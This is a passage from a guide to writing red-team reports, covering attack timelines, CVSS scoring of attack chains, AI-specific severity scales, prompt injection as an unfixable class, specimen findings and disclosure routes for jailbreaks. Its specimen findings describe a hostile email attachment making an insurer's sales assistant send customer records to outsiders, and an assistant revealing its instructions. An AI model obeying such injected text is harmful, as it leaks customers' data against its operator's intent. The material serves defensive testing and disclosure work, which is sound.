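| Day 5, 19:00 | Same laptop, backup account | Reset the helpdesk lead's password | A reset record that names the backup account |
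| Day 5, 19:04 | Same laptop, helpdesk lead's account | Logged in | A login by someone who is on holiday |

If the testers record times in British Summer Time and the server uses UTC, an analyst who searches for the reset at 19:00 will find nothing, because the server logged it at 18:00. The insurer might then pay for logging that it already has.

Each finding needs evidence and a root cause. SpecterOps says it concentrates on root causes that had a demonstrable impact.

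The report should then rank the fixes, and this order can differ from the order of severity. Removing the backup account's power to reset passwords might take an hour and would cut six of the insurer's seven attack paths. Separating the payments system from the rest of the network might take a year. The insurer should do the quick job this week, even if the testers rate the missing separation as the worse problem.

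Other kinds of test need different reports. HackerOne's sample report for a month-long bounty challenge in 2023 highlights the most severe problem and the most common one, then groups its findings by system, which suits an engineer who looks after one website. Its table of contents lists no attack timeline, so it would be of little use to an analyst who wants to know how an intruder moved between systems.

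### CVSS and the danger of a chain

Most security reports rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a formula calculates the score from the answers to eight questions. Four are about where the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, what access it requires, and whether another person has to do something, such as click a link. The fifth is whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. The last three are about how badly the flaw affects confidentiality, integrity (whether an attacker can change things) and availability. Scores of 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical.

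Two competent people can answer the CVSS questions differently. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026) compares NIST's and HackerOne's answers for 22 flaws. They agreed on 140 of 176 answers (about 80%). For one flaw, HackerOne rated the damage to confidentiality and integrity as low, while NIST rated both as high because it saw nothing to limit the damage. That difference is enough to move the flaw's severity rating from medium to high.

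A bigger problem for a red team is that CVSS usually rates one flaw at a time. Here are illustrative scores for the insurer's route to the payments server:

| What the testers score | CVSS 3.1 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers can read a password in a shared folder | 4.3 | Medium |
| The backup account can reset the helpdesk lead's password | 3.8 | Low |
| The whole chain: a claims handler can take over the payments server | 8.8 | High |

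On its own, the first flaw reveals one password, and the second helps only someone who already controls a powerful account. The last link in the chain, the helpdesk lead's access to the payments server, is part of the lead's job, so it wouldn't appear on a list of flaws. If the engineers start with the flaws rated above 7.0 and never reach the rest, the route stays open.

The testers should therefore score the chain as a separate finding and list its links underneath. CVSS version 4.0 makes this a little easier because it separates harm to the flawed system from harm to other systems. The person scoring still has to know which systems the backup account can reach, and can't learn that from the score.

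### Rating an AI finding

CVSS has no place to record that an attack works on 2% of tries. It also has no obvious category for a sales assistant that promises a landlord insurance cover that the policy excludes. Intigriti, which runs bug bounties, considers CVSS useful for security flaws in AI systems but insufficient for safety problems. For safety problems, it recommends looking at how severe the outcome is, how repeatable it is, and how exposed real users are to it.

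The insurer can get a long way by writing down three things for each finding: how often the failure happens, what access it requires, and what harm follows. These figures are invented:

| Finding | Failure rate | Access needed | Harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile attachment makes the assistant email out other landlords' records | 2% of emails | None, since anyone can email the sales team | Loss of up to 60,000 customers' details | Critical |
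| The assistant wrongly promises cover | 3% of questions about exclusions | None, and no attacker is necessary | A landlord relies on a false promise | High |
| The assistant reveals its instructions | 60% of requests | An employee's login | Little, because they contain no secrets | Low |

Ranking these findings by failure rate alone would put them in the wrong order, because the number of opportunities to fail also matters. If landlords ask 2,000 questions a month about exclusions, a 3% failure rate means about 60 false promises.

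Several organisations have proposed more formal scores. OWASP released version 0.8 of its scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an amount for what the agent can do. The testers give the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, including its ability to act without approval, the power of its tools, and its memory between sessions. The formula is:

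score = (base + (10 − base) × factor total / 10 × threat) × mitigation

The threat value is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated it, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation value runs from 0.67 to 1.

Suppose the leak of landlords' records has a base score of 7.0 and the assistant's factors total 5. With a demonstrated attack and no mitigation, the score is 8.5. If the insurer then limits the assistant's tools enough to lower that factor from 1 to 0.5, the score falls only to 8.3, even though the broker can no longer get the customer list. To show the improvement, the testers would have to recalculate the base score or give credit for mitigation. The scoring system grades unpredictable behaviour, one of the ten factors, on the same three-step scale as the others, so attacks that work 1% and 40% of the time could get the same score.

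OWASP warns against averaging these scores or giving much weight to decimal differences. A team should treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equally urgent because both are critical.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10, and a report must reach a threshold score to be eligible for the bounty programme. The share of AI vendors affected counts for 25% of the score, the share of models for 15%, and the range of subjects the jailbreak works on and the danger of the resulting output for 30% each. A technique that works on one vendor out of five and one model out of ten can't score above about 6.7, however dangerous it is. That makes sense for a programme looking for widespread weaknesses, but the insurer has only one assistant to protect, so the number of other systems with the same flaw shouldn't affect how it rates a finding.

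Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic modelled the scale on CVSS and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Ratings depend on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers could obtain it.

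The baseline for the first of those questions changes over time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds the software flaw Log4Shell. That would have been serious in December 2021, but today the rating would be zero because every scanner detects it. The draft also lets assessors raise a rating, but never lower it, if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other findings. The same rule could help network testers rate attack paths.

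### Flaws that nobody can patch

Engineers can correct many ordinary flaws with a small code change, but some AI flaws have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues cite adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a model misidentify them. Researchers have studied these for more than a decade with little progress. Prompt injection poses a similar problem for the insurer, which can block one hostile message but can't be sure the model will ignore the next.

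Sinha and colleagues point out that security teams have lived with such problems before. Spectre is a family of flaws in modern processors that can let one program infer another's secret data, and nobody can remove it completely from existing designs. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, is insecure by design but too widespread to replace. In both cases, the industry blocks particular attacks where it can, makes others harder to carry out, and adds layers of defence.

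The comparison is helpful, though it may make prompt injection sound more manageable than it is. A Spectre attacker generally needs considerable skill and a way to run code on the victim's machine, while the rival broker needs only an email address. The insurer does have the advantage that it can still redesign its assistant, whereas nobody can redesign the whole internet. Sinha and colleagues want companies to adopt secure designs before insecure ones become entrenched.

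They also propose recording a flaw with no known fix as a class, and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. Conventional security already makes a similar distinction with two public catalogues. CWE lists kinds of weakness, and CVE lists individual flaws in particular products.

The insurer could have one entry for the class "the assistant sometimes obeys text from outsiders", which stays open as long as the insurer uses a model with that weakness. It would also have separate entries under that one for the attachment that leaks records and for a web-form message that changes contact details. The engineers can close each of these entries once they have blocked the attack and the testers have checked the fix. With only one entry, they would either close it too early, after stopping one attack, or leave it open forever and have no way to record their progress.

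### Two specimen findings

A retest checks that a fix worked. A regression test repeats the check later, in case another change has undone the fix. The first specimen comes from the insurer's network:

| | The backup account can take over a helpdesk administrator |
|---|---|
| What happened | On day five, the testers used the backup account to reset the helpdesk lead's password, then reached the payments server. |
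| Severity | High as part of the chain, low alone |
| Root cause | An engineer set up the backup account by copying an administrator's permissions, and nobody reviews accounts that belong to software. |
| Fix | Remove the reset permission and change the backup account's password today. Review all other software accounts within a month. |
| Retest | Log in as the backup account and try to reset a test administrator's password. The directory should refuse. Check that the nightly backup still runs. |
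| Regression test | Every night, list the accounts that can reset an administrator's password, and raise an alert if a new one appears. |

Changing only the password would have blocked the exact route the testers took. But anyone who later found the new password, or took over the reporting server that the backup account runs on, could still have used the reset permission.

The second finding is the data leak from the sales assistant:

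| | A hostile attachment makes the assistant email out customer records |
|---|---|
| What happened | The testers sent one property list 300 times. On six occasions, the assistant emailed an invented landlord's record to an outside address. |
| Severity | Critical, because anyone can send the email and the assistant can read 60,000 records |
| Root cause | The model can't reliably tell data from instructions, and its tools can open any record and email any address. |
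| Fix | Let the lookup tool open only the record the employee has selected on a screen the model can't change. Send replies only to the address on that record. |
| Retest | Replace the model with a script that asks for other records and other addresses. The tools should refuse every request. Then repeat the original attack, new variations, and the same attack through the web form. |
| Regression test | Run the script before every release. Repeat the attacks whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. |

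An engineer might prefer a quicker fix, such as adding a line to the system prompt that forbids the assistant from following instructions in attachments. Suppose the testers then send the same file another 300 times and nothing leaks. The new line has probably helped, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a broker who sends 500 emails would almost certainly succeed at least once. The broker could also rewrite the attack to get round the new wording, or the provider could replace the model with one that follows the line less reliably.

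Narrower permissions protect the other records even if the assistant obeys the broker. The insurer can also add the line, since that takes almost no effort, but adding it isn't enough to close the finding.

The retest should also check that the fix hasn't caused new problems, as Majumdar and colleagues recommend. A salesperson should use the restricted assistant for an ordinary day's work. If it can't answer routine questions about a landlord with two policies, the sales team will ask for the old permissions back.

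### When the flaw is in a supplier's model

Suppose the insurer's testers find a kind of disguised text that overrides the training of the provider's model in any application. The insurer can't repair the model, and the provider may take months to respond, so the insurer should first limit what its own assistant can do. It should then report the flaw to the provider through coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

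The report should include the model version, the settings, the full conversation and the number of attempts, and replace real customers with invented ones. Testing the model outside the assistant first will help show whether the fault lies in the model or in the insurer's own software. Sinha and colleagues advise clients and testers to agree beforehand on who will report the fault. If the client will do it, the testers should consider following up.

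Where to send it depends on the company and the kind of flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, described the routes for reporting jailbreaks in August:

| Company and type of jailbreak | Route | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Open programme on HackerOne | No payment and no confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing, and can tell other affected companies. |
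| Anthropic and OpenAI, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Bounty programmes | Researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. They need consent to disclose anything outside the programme. |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Excluded from any vulnerability programmes they have | Google offers feedback buttons in its products, and SpaceXAI an email address. |

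Barton-Cooper used SpaceXAI's address in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. Even with those contacts, Gleave reports, developers dispute how severe a finding is and don't promise to act on it. These accounts come from two people who want the system to change, but the programmes' published terms support much of their complaint.

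The insurer's flaw is a prompt injection, so it might fit better in OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts injections that hijack a user's agent. Before the insurer joins any programme, its lawyers should check the confidentiality terms. If the terms would stop the company from telling its regulator or customers about a leak, it would be better off without the bounty.

Secrecy has a purpose, since a criminal could use a published jailbreak before the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep full prompts and harmful outputs private, but want them to be free to describe the problem in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and to warn governments and other affected developers.

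Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Even if fixes do take a long time, companies that use the model need to know about the danger so they can restrict their own applications. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer disclosure periods for such flaws, especially in models that people can download, because a developer can't repair copies already on other people's computers.

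A flaw that affects several suppliers needs a coordinator. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, has filled this role for ordinary software since 1988. It now also takes AI reports through FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues developed with input from 49 experts. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE number so other users of the product can look it up.

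FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). The insurer should therefore also contact its provider directly. SAFE, a separate draft framework, covers sharing findings after an AI security incident (Mboizi, 2026, *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*).

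### How much gets fixed

HackerOne reports that the gap between finding flaws and fixing them is widening. Submissions to its platform rose 76% in a year, to a record in March 2026. It confirmed about 25% of findings as exploitable, roughly the same share as before, so the number of real flaws reported grew about as fast as submissions. Critical and high-severity flaws made up 32%, compared with 26% to 28% in the past.

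HackerOne published these figures while promoting a service to help companies deal with the surge, so it benefits if readers worry about a backlog. The figures count incoming flaws, which supports the claim that engineers have more to do, but they don't show what share of findings companies leave unfixed. The repeated weaknesses in the Bank of England's CBEST tests suggest that some problems last for years, but those results don't give that share either.

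The insurer can measure its own fix rate if it decides what "fixed" means. Suppose a test produces 40 findings and, six months later, the engineers have marked 34 (85%) as closed. The testers then retest 20 of the 34 and can still exploit five. That leaves 15 of the 40 findings, or 38%, with a confirmed fix, and nobody has retested the other 14 marked as closed. If the six findings still open include the backup account's reset permission, most of the routes to the payments server are open too.

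Majumdar and colleagues note that an organisation doesn't have to address every risk its red team identifies. The insurer might reasonably leave its sales assistant's instructions exposed, since they contain no secrets today. But somebody with authority over the budget should sign for each risk the company accepts and set a date to review it, because the risk can change. For example, an engineer could later paste a password into the assistant's instructions.
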